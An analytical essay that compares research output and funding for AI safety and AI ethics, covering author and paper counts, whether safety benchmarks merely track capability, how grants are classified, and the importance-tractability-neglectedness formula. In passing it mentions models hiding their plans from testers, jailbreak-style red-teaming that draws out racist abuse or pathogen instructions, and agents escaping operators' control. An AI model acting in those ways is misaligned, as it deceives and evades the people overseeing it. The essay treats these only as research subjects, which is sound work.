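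*Self regulation in AI* (2023), an analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, found that 3.23% of OpenAI's AI employees worked in AI ethics and policy, the highest share among the large companies examined. A share doesn't give a headcount, but at a company with 10,000 AI employees, 2% would be 200 people, more than most safety organizations employ. The category also includes policy staff, who may work on catastrophic risk, and the figures predate three years of hiring and reorganization.

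### Counting authors

Roytburg and Miller's collection is the only source that counts people on both agendas by the same method, based on the keywords in their papers. Subtracting the number of authors with two or more papers from the total gives the number who wrote only one.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors of one paper | 8,401 | 6,261 | 1,464 |
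| Authors of two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

Safety and ethics had almost the same number of papers, but safety had a third more authors, possibly because safety papers have longer author lists. The collection has about 3.4 safety-only authors per safety paper and 2.5 ethics-only authors per ethics paper.

Mixed authors are the smallest group overall but the largest among people with two or more papers. Much of this follows from the classification rule. An author counts as safety-only if every keyword match in all of their papers comes from the safety list, so a single ethics term in any paper makes an otherwise safety-only author mixed. Authors with more papers therefore have more chances to be classified as mixed.

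If each of a safety researcher's papers has a 10% chance of including an ethics term (9.5% of papers in the collection are mixed), the researcher has a 10% chance of counting as mixed after one paper, 19% after two, 41% after five and 65% after ten. In the collection, 9% of authors with one paper are mixed, compared with 51% of those with two or more. The 51% seems too high for this effect alone unless most of those authors wrote about seven papers, so some must also have written separate papers in each field.

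Even so, the 51% is weak evidence that half of the regular authors work on both agendas, because a fairness paper can use a safety term without being about catastrophic risk.

An author is also far from equivalent to an FTE. A student who helped with one experiment in 2021 counts the same as somebody who has led a fairness laboratory for six years, and 78% of the authors have only one paper in the collection. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on guesses about the time each author spent. It assumes the work was spread evenly over six years.

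| Assumed time spent | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in total for authors of one paper; a tenth of working time for the rest | 240 FTEs | 190 FTEs | 250 FTEs |
| Three months in total for authors of one paper; half of working time for the rest | 970 FTEs | 760 FTEs | 1,230 FTEs |

The two rows' totals differ by a factor of more than four, but in both rows safety outnumbers ethics by about 1.3 to 1. That ratio holds only if authors in the two fields spend similar amounts of time on their papers, and it leaves out the mixed group. Under the second row's assumptions, counting all the mixed authors as ethics researchers would give 1,990 FTEs in ethics and 970 in safety, while counting them all as safety researchers would give 760 in ethics and 2,200 in safety.

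## How should work that serves both agendas be counted?

Either field could come out ahead in the author counts, depending on which one the mixed authors were assigned to. Papers and grants are similarly hard to classify, because much technical work is dual-purpose research, which could reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk. Interpretability, training on human feedback, red-teaming and robustness cause most of the difficulty. The categories covering these subjects make up 78% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count.

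### Four subjects that could serve either agenda

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks. Their work could show that loan-screening software uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, or that a very capable model is hiding its plans from its testers. Few papers address either problem directly, and only 2% of the 761 interpretability papers in the count mention harm to people in their abstracts. One of the few safety papers on race presents a method for interpreting image generators and also uses it to analyse bias.

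In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a program learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the AI model to give answers that the program scores highly. This can make a chatbot less insulting or prejudiced. Researchers worried about catastrophe hoped it would also get AI systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down as rules. However, Silva and Oduro cite a 2025 paper which found that alignment training, the category that includes this method, harmed racialized users.

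A red-teaming technique that gets a chatbot to write racist abuse might also get it to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. About 22% of the red-teaming papers mention harm to people, a far higher share than in interpretability. Silva and Oduro's rules classify attacks that extract personal data from a large language model as safety work, but methods for training a model without exposing anyone's data as ethics work. A paper that finds a privacy leak and a paper that fixes it can therefore be counted in different fields.

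Robustness is a system's ability to keep working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. A car that fails to recognize pedestrians in fog could injure someone today. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons also has to be robust, because people will try to trick it. Silva and Oduro count robustness work on language models as safety but leave robustness work on image classifiers out of both fields.

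### When a safety subject becomes ordinary engineering

A search of preprints found 25 papers on training with human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold rise. Interpretability papers rose about tenfold over the same period, from 69 to 657.

The human-feedback figure mostly shows companies and university engineers adopting a useful technique. Researchers interested in AI safety helped develop it in 2017, and it became a standard step in building chatbots after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Someone who published on it in 2025 may only have wanted a model that writes better code or costs less to train.

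Counting all 1,777 papers as safety would add more papers for 2025 than the 1,282 that Silva and Oduro counted in the whole safety field that year. Counting none of them would leave out researchers still looking for where the method fails, and would make the safety field appear to shrink just as one of its ideas reached hundreds of millions of users. Silva and Oduro found 398 papers on all kinds of alignment training in six years, but they covered only ten conferences and excluded papers in which safety was a side issue.

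### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI models. If larger and more capable models automatically score higher on a "safety" benchmark, a company can advertise ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how many benchmarks allow this.

They ran 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability and combined the results into one score per model. They then compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with the ability score is hard to tell apart from a test of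 ability.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It makes the same decisions for different groups | 0.33 |
| TAP | It resists attempts to get around its rules | −0.43 |
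| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinions | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. The MT-Bench result is the most relevant to human-feedback training, because it suggests that people largely prefer the answers of more capable models. Among tests of resistance to attack, more capable models mostly scored higher on older ones such as AdvGLUE, which adds typos and reworded sentences to language questions. This was not true of tests that try to talk a chatbot out of its rules, such as TAP. More capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks in the table.

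The half can't be turned into a share of papers, because a researcher can use MT-Bench or TruthfulQA properly by testing one model before and after applying a safety method, which keeps the model's size the same. Ren and colleagues accept this, but say that such norms tend to weaken once a benchmark becomes popular. They also had views on which subjects deserve the safety label. Nine of the twelve worked at the Center for AI Safety, which is concerned with catastrophic risk, and the group argued that alignment theory was a poor guide to research.

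Safetywashing may not be limited to safety research, even though most of the bias benchmarks had low correlations with ability. A later paper, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), compared the rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks for bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to rankings on tests of ability than to rankings on other benchmarks in the same group.

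The clearest example is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, which lets them present better reasoning as less bias.

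Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format was a better predictor than a shared subject of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. They don't conclude from this that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently.

The choice of score matters a lot in safety tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents' actions and identify the unsafe ones. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 on R-Judge's main score, beating five of the 21 models with usable results. Models with more general knowledge tended to get higher main scores, but general knowledge had little relation to the share of harmless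 records a model correctly judged safe.

Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came out safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but it recognized only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing from failing, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between the two benchmarks across seven models, but almost none (+0.02) across 18. The 2024 results came from a larger set of models, but correlations for single benchmarks still deserve some caution.

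### Five ways to sort the work

Whether a paper counts as work on present harms or on catastrophic risk can depend on whether it is sorted by its author's motive, its abstract or its funder. In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student who fears that humans will lose control of AI finds a way to make a chatbot reveal home addresses from its training data. The abstract describes the danger to the people who live at those addresses, and Coefficient Giving paid for the research.

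**Sorting by the author's motive** would count this as catastrophic-risk work. The rule fits the complaint of neglect because that complaint is usually about how many people are trying to solve a problem. Someone who is trying to solve it will probably also contribute more than someone whose work happens to help. But papers seldom state a motive, and authors have reasons to adjust the ones they do state. Ren and colleagues suggest that some researchers describe their work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers, and that readers tend to accept anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. Almost any AI paper could be said to help prevent a catastrophe if the argument has enough steps.

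**Sorting by subject** would also put the paper under safety, at least by Silva and Oduro's rule for attacks that extract data. A paper's subject is usually clear from its title or abstract, so other people can check the count by repeating it. But a subject's connection to safety can change over time. A rule that put every paper on human feedback under safety would have been reasonable in 2017 and badly misleading by 2025.

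**Sorting by the harm named** would make the paper present-harm work, because its abstract describes a loss of privacy. This rule is the closest to the definitions of the two agendas, which both refer to kinds of harm. But it leaves many papers unsorted. In Silva and Oduro's count, 37% of safety abstracts name no harm at all, and only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups. Abstracts are also short, so they may omit a concern that the paper discusses at length.

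**Sorting by the funder's aim** would move the paper back to the catastrophic-risk side. This is often the easiest rule to apply to money, because a foundation usually knows which of its programmes made a grant. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) explained in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it wanted to reduce catastrophic risk from very powerful AI, and that it supported projects that might help "regardless of whether that work is itself motivated by transformative AI concerns". It expected much of that work to deal with more immediate issues. A count by funder's aim would therefore class some research on present problems as catastrophic-risk work.

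The rule is harder to apply when a study has several funders. The study of 56 benchmarks, which covers both bias and refusal of dangerous requests, acknowledges Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the MacArthur Foundation, the National Science Foundation, Microsoft and Google. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are among the main funders of catastrophic-risk work, while MacArthur belongs to Humanity AI, so no single aim covers all the funders.

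**Fractional shares** would split a paper between the agendas, perhaps half to each, so that it isn't assigned wholly to one or counted twice. Somebody still has to choose the fractions. Open Philanthropy reviewed 37 grants it made between 2015 and 2020 and estimated whether less than 35%, between 35% and 90%, or more than 90% of each had supported AI governance. It put 22 grants in the top band and 15 in the other two, and called its estimates "just guesses". Its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was in the middle band, so the governance share could have been anywhere from $10.5 million to $27 million. A split between present harms and catastrophic risk would be at least as uncertain.

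The least bad way to compare the two agendas is probably to sort work by the harm it names, with a separate row for work that names both kinds or neither. Readers can then add that row to whichever side they think it helps. The row would be large, but without it the count would look more precise than it is.

### How well do classifiers agree?

Silva and Oduro ran a check with a second language model, and on three of the decisions the two models agreed on 85% of papers. This is some evidence of how easy the rules are to apply.

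| What the models had to decide | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which group of subjects the paper belongs to | 85% | About 12% | 0.83 |
| Whether the abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | About 50% | 0.70 |
| Whether ethics or safety is central to the paper | 85% | About 72% | 0.46 |

Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two classifiers achieve. Suppose two people each approve nine papers out of ten at random, without reading them. They will agree on about 82% of papers, and their kappa will be zero. The formula is:

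kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance figures in the table come from solving this formula for chance agreement. With many subject groups to choose from, two models would rarely pick the same one by luck, so 85% agreement is a good result. Most papers passed the centrality test, so two models guessing at the same pass rates would have agreed on about 72% of papers. The real models agreed on 85%, which is 13 of the possible 28 percentage points above chance and gives 0.46.

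Researchers usually call a kappa of 0.46 moderate agreement. The margin of error runs from 0.30 to 0.61. Kappa tends to understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, and Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed for that situation, gives 0.79. The label is therefore more reliable than the kappa suggests, though still weak.

The second model was also more lenient. The first passed 77% of the papers, and the published figures imply that the second would have passed about nine in ten, adding roughly 1,200 papers to the two fields together. The researcher who reviewed the disputes usually sided with the stricter first model on centrality. At the earlier screening step, however, the same researcher agreed with the first model in only 12 of 30 disputes. In the other 18, the model had included papers that it should have left out.

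These results are roughly what one would expect from the five rules. Subjects are easy to label consistently, harms are harder, and how much a concern matters to the author is hardest. But the two models worked from the same written instructions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the instructions were right. When Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's, which were based on different definitions, the labels matched for 97% of the papers from the ethics conference FAccT but only 37% of those from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

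### Recounting the papers

Silva and Oduro count 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers for 2020–2025. Someone who thinks the dual-purpose subjects have become ordinary engineering could exclude interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398). That leaves 601 safety papers, or about 7 ethics papers for each safety paper. A stricter count might include only the 28 papers on dangerous capabilities, deception, control and biological risk, the subjects most directly related to catastrophic risk, which gives about 150 ethics papers for each safety paper.

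The last ratio compares a very strict definition of safety with a very loose definition of ethics. The ethics total includes 949 papers on privacy, many of them about mathematical techniques for training models on sensitive data. A company might want those techniques to satisfy a regulator or to get access to hospital records, much as it might want red-teaming to protect a product. Removing the privacy papers leaves 3,277 ethics papers.

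An even stricter test would keep only ethics papers that audit a system or use evidence from one already deployed. Many fairness papers do neither. They test an algorithm on a standard dataset, and the algorithm may or may not reduce discrimination later, just as an interpretability method may or may not help catch a deceptive model. About 4.9% of the ethics papers include an audit and 4.8% use evidence from deployed systems. Some papers probably do both, so between about 210 and 410 would pass.

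| | All 2,182 safety papers | 601, without three dual-purpose subjects | 28 closest to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,226 ethics papers | Ethics leads 1.9 to 1 | Ethics leads 7 to 1 | Ethics leads 150 to 1 |
| 3,277, without privacy | Ethics leads 1.5 to 1 | Ethics leads 5.5 to 1 | Ethics leads 117 to 1 |
| 210–410 with audits or deployed systems | Safety leads 5–11 to 1 | Safety leads 1.5–3 to 1 | Ethics leads 7–15 to 1 |

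Someone arguing that research on catastrophe barely exists could cite the top right cell of this table, and someone arguing that safety has crowded out the study of real harm could cite the bottom left. The fairest comparisons are the three cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the criteria for both sides are similarly strict. Ethics leads in all three, by between about 2 to 1 and 15 to 1.

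The comparison in the bottom right cell is still rough, because the strict test for safety selects papers by subject and the strict test for ethics selects them by evidence. Selecting both by subject would mean comparing the 28 safety papers with, for example, the 85 ethics papers on labour and surveillance, a ratio of about 3 to 1 in favour of ethics. Conference counts also leave out company reports and law reviews, which affects small groups like these the most.

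Counting papers fractionally gives a result in between. If each paper in the three dual-purpose subjects counts as half a safety paper, and each privacy paper as half an ethics paper, the totals are about 3,750 for ethics and 1,390 for safety, or 2.7 to 1. If each dual-purpose paper instead counts as a quarter of a safety paper, the ratio rises to 3.8 to 1, and if it counts as three-quarters, the ratio falls to 2.1 to 1.

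The recount also affects the claim that safety overtook ethics in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213. Removing only the safety papers about understanding models puts ethics ahead by 1,213 to about 865. Removing only the ethics papers about privacy widens safety's lead to 1,282 to about 946. Removing both groups leaves ethics narrowly ahead, by about 946 to 865.

### Grants that cross the line

The same sorting rules put some of the grants in the funding totals in different categories. In the table, the first column after the amount is based on the funder's apparent aim, and the last is based on the purpose or harm that someone has described.

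| Grant | Amount | By funder's aim | By stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packard, International Dialogues on AI Safety | $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 | Unclear in 2025; closer to present harms in 2026 | Closer to catastrophic risk |
| Humanity AI, Partnership on AI | $500,000 in 2026 | Present harms | Mostly present harms, partly either |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI's effects on young people | About $33 million in 2026, if its four areas get equal shares | Part of a programme that is mostly about catastrophic risk | Present harms |

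The Packard Foundation filed its two grants to the same project under different headings, the 2025 grant under special initiatives and the 2026 grant under a programme called "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Someone who searched only that programme would find $150,000 and might well class it as work on rights, not as support for meetings about reducing AI's risks. Packard's description doesn't specify which risks, so the project's purpose is also open to interpretation.

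Humanity AI's grant to Partnership on AI has the opposite problem, because the funder's aim is clear but the recipient's work is mixed. In its announcement of the grant, Partnership on AI (2026) says it wants to help workers steer AI towards higher incomes and less inequality, help people tell what is authentic, and assess new technologies such as AI agents early enough to prepare precautions and regulations.

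The first two aims, on work and misinformation, belong to the present-harm agenda. The third, early assessment of agents, serves both agendas because it could uncover a shopping assistant that overcharges its users or an agent that escapes its operators' control. The announcement doesn't give a budget for each aim, but as an illustration, an equal three-way split would put about $333,000 under present harms and $167,000 under dual-purpose work.

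The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience involves much larger sums. Zaremba lists AI's effects on young people alongside threats such as engineered pandemics, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts the whole programme as AI safety. Classifying projects by the harm they address would move most of the work on young people to the present-harms agenda, although some of it may study how AI can help them.

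OpenAI, the company that the foundation controls, also files such work under "Safety". Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) announces $5 million for independent research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. The company expects the effects to depend on what teenagers use AI for and on the support around them, so the research may find benefits as well as harms. The $5 million comes from the company, so adding it to the foundation's grants would mix two funders that are easy to confuse.

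A few doubtful classifications can change the present-harm total far more than the catastrophic-risk total. Counting an extra $33 million as catastrophic-risk work would raise the low estimate of philanthropic commitments for 2026 by only 3%, but counting it as present-harm work would nearly triple the $18 million in grants traced to Humanity AI since its launch.

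## What can a funding figure show about neglect?

Even if everyone agreed which agenda each grant serves, a total would only show how much money each agenda gets. People who call a problem neglected usually also mean that an extra dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. Effective altruists have a formula that connects how much funding a problem gets to how much good an extra dollar would do. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, made it quantitative in late 2014, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours adopted his version.

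### The formula

Good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", because each appears once on the top and once on the bottom. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollar.

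Neglectedness in this sense depends only on how much money a problem already gets. An extra $1 million raises a $100 million budget by 1% and a $1 billion budget by 0.1%. A funding total therefore measures only one of the three factors.

To estimate tractability, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* recommends asking what fraction of the remaining problem would be solved if the resources going to it doubled. 80,000 Hours says doubling might remove 10–100% of the damage on an easy problem, but only 1% on a slow one.

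### Logarithmic returns

The ratios always multiply to the right answer because the middle terms cancel. Comparing budgets requires the further assumption that tractability stays about the same as spending grows, so that each doubling of the money solves the same share of the problem. If going from $10 million to $20 million solves 2%, going from $20 million to $40 million solves another 2% for twice the money. Under this assumption, progress grows with the logarithm of spending, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

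Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect diminishing returns in research and lobbying. A field contains many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, and the harder ones are not reliably more valuable. Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, and solving any of them does equal good. If people solve the cheapest first, the first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion.

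Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on all its problems at once, with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next unit of effort would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units. In the model it fell by a factor of only 1.4, or 1.9 with 200 problems. Logarithmic returns fit the smaller field less well because it was close to running out of problems. In a companion paper, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt found roughly the predicted pattern in data on drug approvals, manufacturing costs and the history of research.

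### When the next dollar is worth more

The rule can fail in very small fields. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes looking into causes that almost nobody worked on, such as the welfare of fish used as bait. A new organization in such a field has no experienced staff to hire and no earlier research to build on, and must persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. The first $100,000 might achieve almost nothing, while the tenth $100,000 might achieve a good deal. One commenter replied that the calculation should therefore include the size of the gift, since only a large donor can pay the set-up costs.

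Other activities become more valuable as they grow. Donny Feng, writing in April 2026, describes returns that follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, rapid gains and a plateau. Each new solar factory still helps to cut costs for the next, even though solar looks crowded. Global investment in renewable energy, dominated by solar power, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Feng suggests that AI safety laws could work similarly, because a common standard is more useful when more places adopt it. Advocacy for a law also has a threshold. If a bill needs 51 votes, a campaign that wins over 45 legislators has spent its money without passing a law, and the next six votes are worth far more than the previous six.

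A field can also have little money because few people in it could use more. Donors call the amount an organization can spend well its "room for more funding". A commenter on the essay *Against neglectedness* suggested combining money and skilled people in one measure:

effective resources = √(money × people)

Under this formula, quadrupling a field's money without adding anyone only doubles its effective resources, while each new recruit adds twice as much as before. So a rising budget could make further donations less useful and additional workers more useful. Coefficient Giving staff describe something like this in AI safety, where they say the main shortage is of people to choose grants.

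### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. One agenda gets $300 million a year and another gets $100 million. Solving either problem completely would be worth 10,000 points of good, and doubling either budget would solve 1% of the problem.

An extra $1 million raises the richer agenda's budget by about 0.33% and the poorer agenda's by 1%. If a 100% rise in either budget solves 1% of that agenda's problem, the money solves about 0.0033% of the richer agenda's problem, worth 0.33 points, or 0.01% of the poorer agenda's, worth one point. The $1 million is therefore worth three times as much in the poorer agenda, which is exactly the ratio of the two budgets.

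This arithmetic slightly understates both figures because it spreads the gains from a doubling evenly over all the added money. With logarithmic returns, the first dollars added do about 1.4 times as much good as the average added dollar. The correction is the same for both agendas, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| What differs, apart from the money | Points from $1 million to the richer agenda | Points from $1 million to the poorer agenda |
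|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 1 |
| The richer agenda's problem is 3 times as important | 1 | 1 |
| It is 10 times as important | 3.33 | 1 |
| It is 4 times as tractable | 1.33 | 1 |
| It is twice as important and twice as tractable | 1.33 | 1 |
| It is 10 times as important but a fifth as tractable | 0.67 | 1 |

The ranking reverses when the better-funded agenda's advantage in importance, multiplied by its advantage in tractability, exceeds three. That threshold depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of the next dollar were inversely proportional to the square root of spending, the combined advantage would only have to exceed about 1.7. If it were inversely proportional to the square of spending, the advantage would have to exceed nine. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, makes the general point that money already spent has to be translated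 into the value of the next dollar, and that the curves for doing so differ in scale and shape between problems.

A threefold funding gap is small by the standards of people who use the formula. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, so three times the money lowers an agenda's score by about one point. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when total scores differ by four points or more, a hundredfold difference, and it treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. Differences in tractability alone could easily outweigh a threefold funding gap. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an EA Forum analysis, treats a hundredfold range as the normal limit on how much problems differ in tractability.

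### Compared with what?

Calling an agenda underfunded implies a comparison, and people use at least three.

Comparing funding with **the size of the harm** comes closest to the formula, and it works well when both harms are measured in the same unit. Using 2013 data, 80,000 Hours attributes 8% of the world's ill health to cancer and 2.7% to malaria, so cancer would need about three times malaria's budget for the two to get equal money per year of healthy life lost.

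AI has no such common unit, so somebody would have to weigh sick patients whom a hospital algorithm passed over against a change in the probability of a disaster. 80,000 Hours publishes an exchange rate that treats cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. It also says such trade-offs are extremely uncertain and depend heavily on value judgements. Someone who thought the rate was wrong by a factor of ten would have a reason to reverse any ranking based on a threefold funding gap.

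**Spending on building AI** gives the largest ratios when compared with spending on safety. Suppose an AI company spends $10 billion on chips and $100 million on safety research, a ratio of 100 to 1. If it then buys another $10 billion of chips, the ratio becomes 200 to 1, although safety spending has not changed. Whether the next safety dollar has become more valuable depends on how the company uses the chips. If it uses them to make more dangerous models, the problem has grown, so its importance has gone up. If it only uses them to serve more customers with the same model, the risk of catastrophe may hardly have changed, while present harms may have grown with the number of users.

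It is reasonable to discuss the ratio with the company, which could move money from one budget to the other. The ratio is less useful to a foundation choosing between two nonprofits. *Everything is neglected* (2026) points out that every field is close to a better-funded one, and that almost any cause looks underfunded compared with the $15 billion a year that Americans spend on ice cream.

**The rest of the field** is the comparison in statements such as "present-harm work gets a quarter of the money". Suppose two agendas get $100 million each, and then one rises to $300 million. The other's share falls from 50% to 25%, but its budget hasn't changed, so the formula gives the same value for its next dollar as before. A falling share is evidence of growing neglect only if the agenda also lost money or its problem got bigger.

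*Everything is neglected* defends a narrower use of such comparisons. Charitable giving has stayed near 2% of income for decades, so a charity that raises a dollar has usually taken it from another charity. A donor can usefully ask which of the options they are considering has less money, preferably for particular topics, such as food systems within climate change. By that standard, comparing the two AI agendas helps a donor who might give to either, but matters much less to one choosing between AI audits and legal aid.

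### Matching the money to the problem

An easy way to exaggerate neglect is to describe a problem broadly when estimating the harm and narrowly when adding up the money. *ITN 201* (2025), a guide to mistakes in using the formula, calls this inflated neglectedness. (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness.)

Suppose discrimination by all kinds of software does 10,000 points of harm and $300 million a year goes to reducing it. Hiring software causes a tenth of the harm and gets a tenth of the money, so the whole problem and the hiring part both have about 33 points of harm for every $1 million. A campaigner who divides the full 10,000 points by the $30 million for hiring software gets 333, which is ten times too high. Comparing the risk from every way AI could cause a catastrophe with the budget for studying deceptive models alone would be the same mistake.

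Narrow definitions can also mislead, even when the arithmetic is right. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to do better in comparisons than a broad one, as malaria does against global health in general. Comparing "deceptive AI" with "all present harms", or "bias in hiring software" with "all catastrophic risks", would give the narrower problem an advantage.

### Does adjacent effort count?

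Much of the work that reduces AI's harms is done for other purposes. Enforcing civil-rights and data-protection law reduces present harms. For catastrophic risk, disease surveillance could detect an engineered pathogen, and ordinary cybersecurity makes it harder to steal a powerful model.

80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. Its example is ageing, which few institutes study directly, though a great deal of general medical research contributes to progress on it. Most of that progress has probably come from the general research. For AI, the ranking can depend on how heavily such indirect work is discounted, as it did in the dispute over how much academics contribute to safety.

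In another invented example, the richer agenda has $300 million in direct money and $500 million in adjacent money, and the poorer one has $100 million in direct money and $2 billion in adjacent money.

| Value of an adjacent dollar, compared with a direct one | Richer agenda, effective total | Poorer agenda, effective total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $350 million | $300 million |
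| 20% | $400 million | $500 million |

The funding ranking of the two agendas reverses when an adjacent dollar counts for about 13% of a direct one. Few people could say with confidence whether a data-protection regulator's budget should count at 5% or 20%.

80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect effort out of neglectedness and adjusts tractability instead. In the 10% row, the poorer agenda has $100 million of direct money but $300 million of effective effort. Doubling the direct money would raise the effective total by only a third, so it would solve less of the problem than the direct budget alone would imply. Either method is fine, but using both would count the indirect effort twice, and using neither would make the agenda look more neglected than it is.

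Adjacent spending can also make direct work more valuable, which a simple discount doesn't account for. An audit showing that hiring software rejects disabled applicants is more useful where a regulator can fine the employer. Similarly, a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen is more useful if public health agencies can act on the warning. A commenter on *Everything is neglected* made a similar argument that GiveWell, which recommends charities, could do so much good because researchers had already studied global health thoroughly but few people had used the results to rank charities.

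### Past results and future money

Funding figures usually cover one year, and 80,000 Hours' scoring table also uses annual spending. But the argument for logarithmic returns is about all the resources ever put into a field, because past work has used up the easy problems. Suppose two fields each get $50 million a year, one for the past 20 years and the other for only the past year. They are equally neglected if measured by annual spending, but the newer field is 20 times more neglected if measured by total spending ($50 million against $1 billion).

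Which measure is better depends on how long results last. A mathematical method for measuring bias stays useful after its inventor retires. An audit of a hospital's software loses much of its value when the hospital replaces the software, and a test of dangerous abilities stops being informative once most models get nearly full marks. Both agendas involve repeated audits and tests because companies keep releasing new systems. Annual spending is the fairer measure for this work, and returns may diminish slowly, since the tenth audit can find as much as the first if each covers a new product.

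Past success also affects the other two factors, in ways that a funding table doesn't show. If earlier grants persuaded companies to fix a fault, less of the problem remains, and their success is a reason to raise the estimate of tractability.

Future money is the hardest to include in a funding figure. 80,000 Hours recommends considering whether resources are growing or shrinking, as well as their current level. If returns are logarithmic and a field's budget is about to grow tenfold, a dollar given after the growth will achieve a tenth as much as a dollar given now. This is a reason to give early to a field that expects rich new donors. But the same forecast makes the field less neglected than it looks from this year's figure, and the donors might not come.

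### Which part of the agenda gets the money?

A funding total also doesn't show how money is divided within an agenda. Suppose $95 million of a $100 million budget goes to one popular topic and $5 million to another that is equally harmful and equally tractable. By the formula, the next dollar does 19 times as much good in the less-funded topic, compared with a threefold difference between the two invented agendas.

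Silva and Oduro's paper counts suggest that some subjects get little research within both present harms and catastrophic risk, such as police surveillance in the first and deceptive AI in the second, although much of the work on these subjects never appears at conferences. A donor who wanted to reduce police surveillance would learn more from a list of the groups working on it than from any total for present harms.

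### Is neglectedness a useful measure at all?

*Against neglectedness* argues that the formula itself is flawed. If nobody works on a problem, the first dollar is an infinite percentage increase, so the calculation breaks down. The formula's middle terms cancel, so any quantity could replace them, even "dragons in Westeros". A donor's percentage contribution also depends on what other people gave. A gift of $100 is a 0.1% increase for a charity that has received $100,000, while $200 is only a 0.02% increase for one that has received $1 million, even though the larger gift buys more.

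A commenter replied that people almost never face a problem with no resources. 80,000 Hours assumes that even an obscure problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The commenter also thought it didn't matter that the factors cancel, because people find them easier to estimate separately than the final answer. That is a good defence of using the formula as a checklist, but a weaker one of using it to produce precise scores, since errors in three rough estimates multiply. Wiblin (2016), writing from inside 80,000 Hours, took a similar position in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, favouring the framework but warning about its use.

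The essay's better objection is about problems where nearly all the benefit comes at the end, such as developing a vaccine. Some people think aligning very advanced AI is like this, because a method that almost works could still lead to disaster. For such problems, the easy steps have little value on their own, so diminishing returns seem irrelevant.

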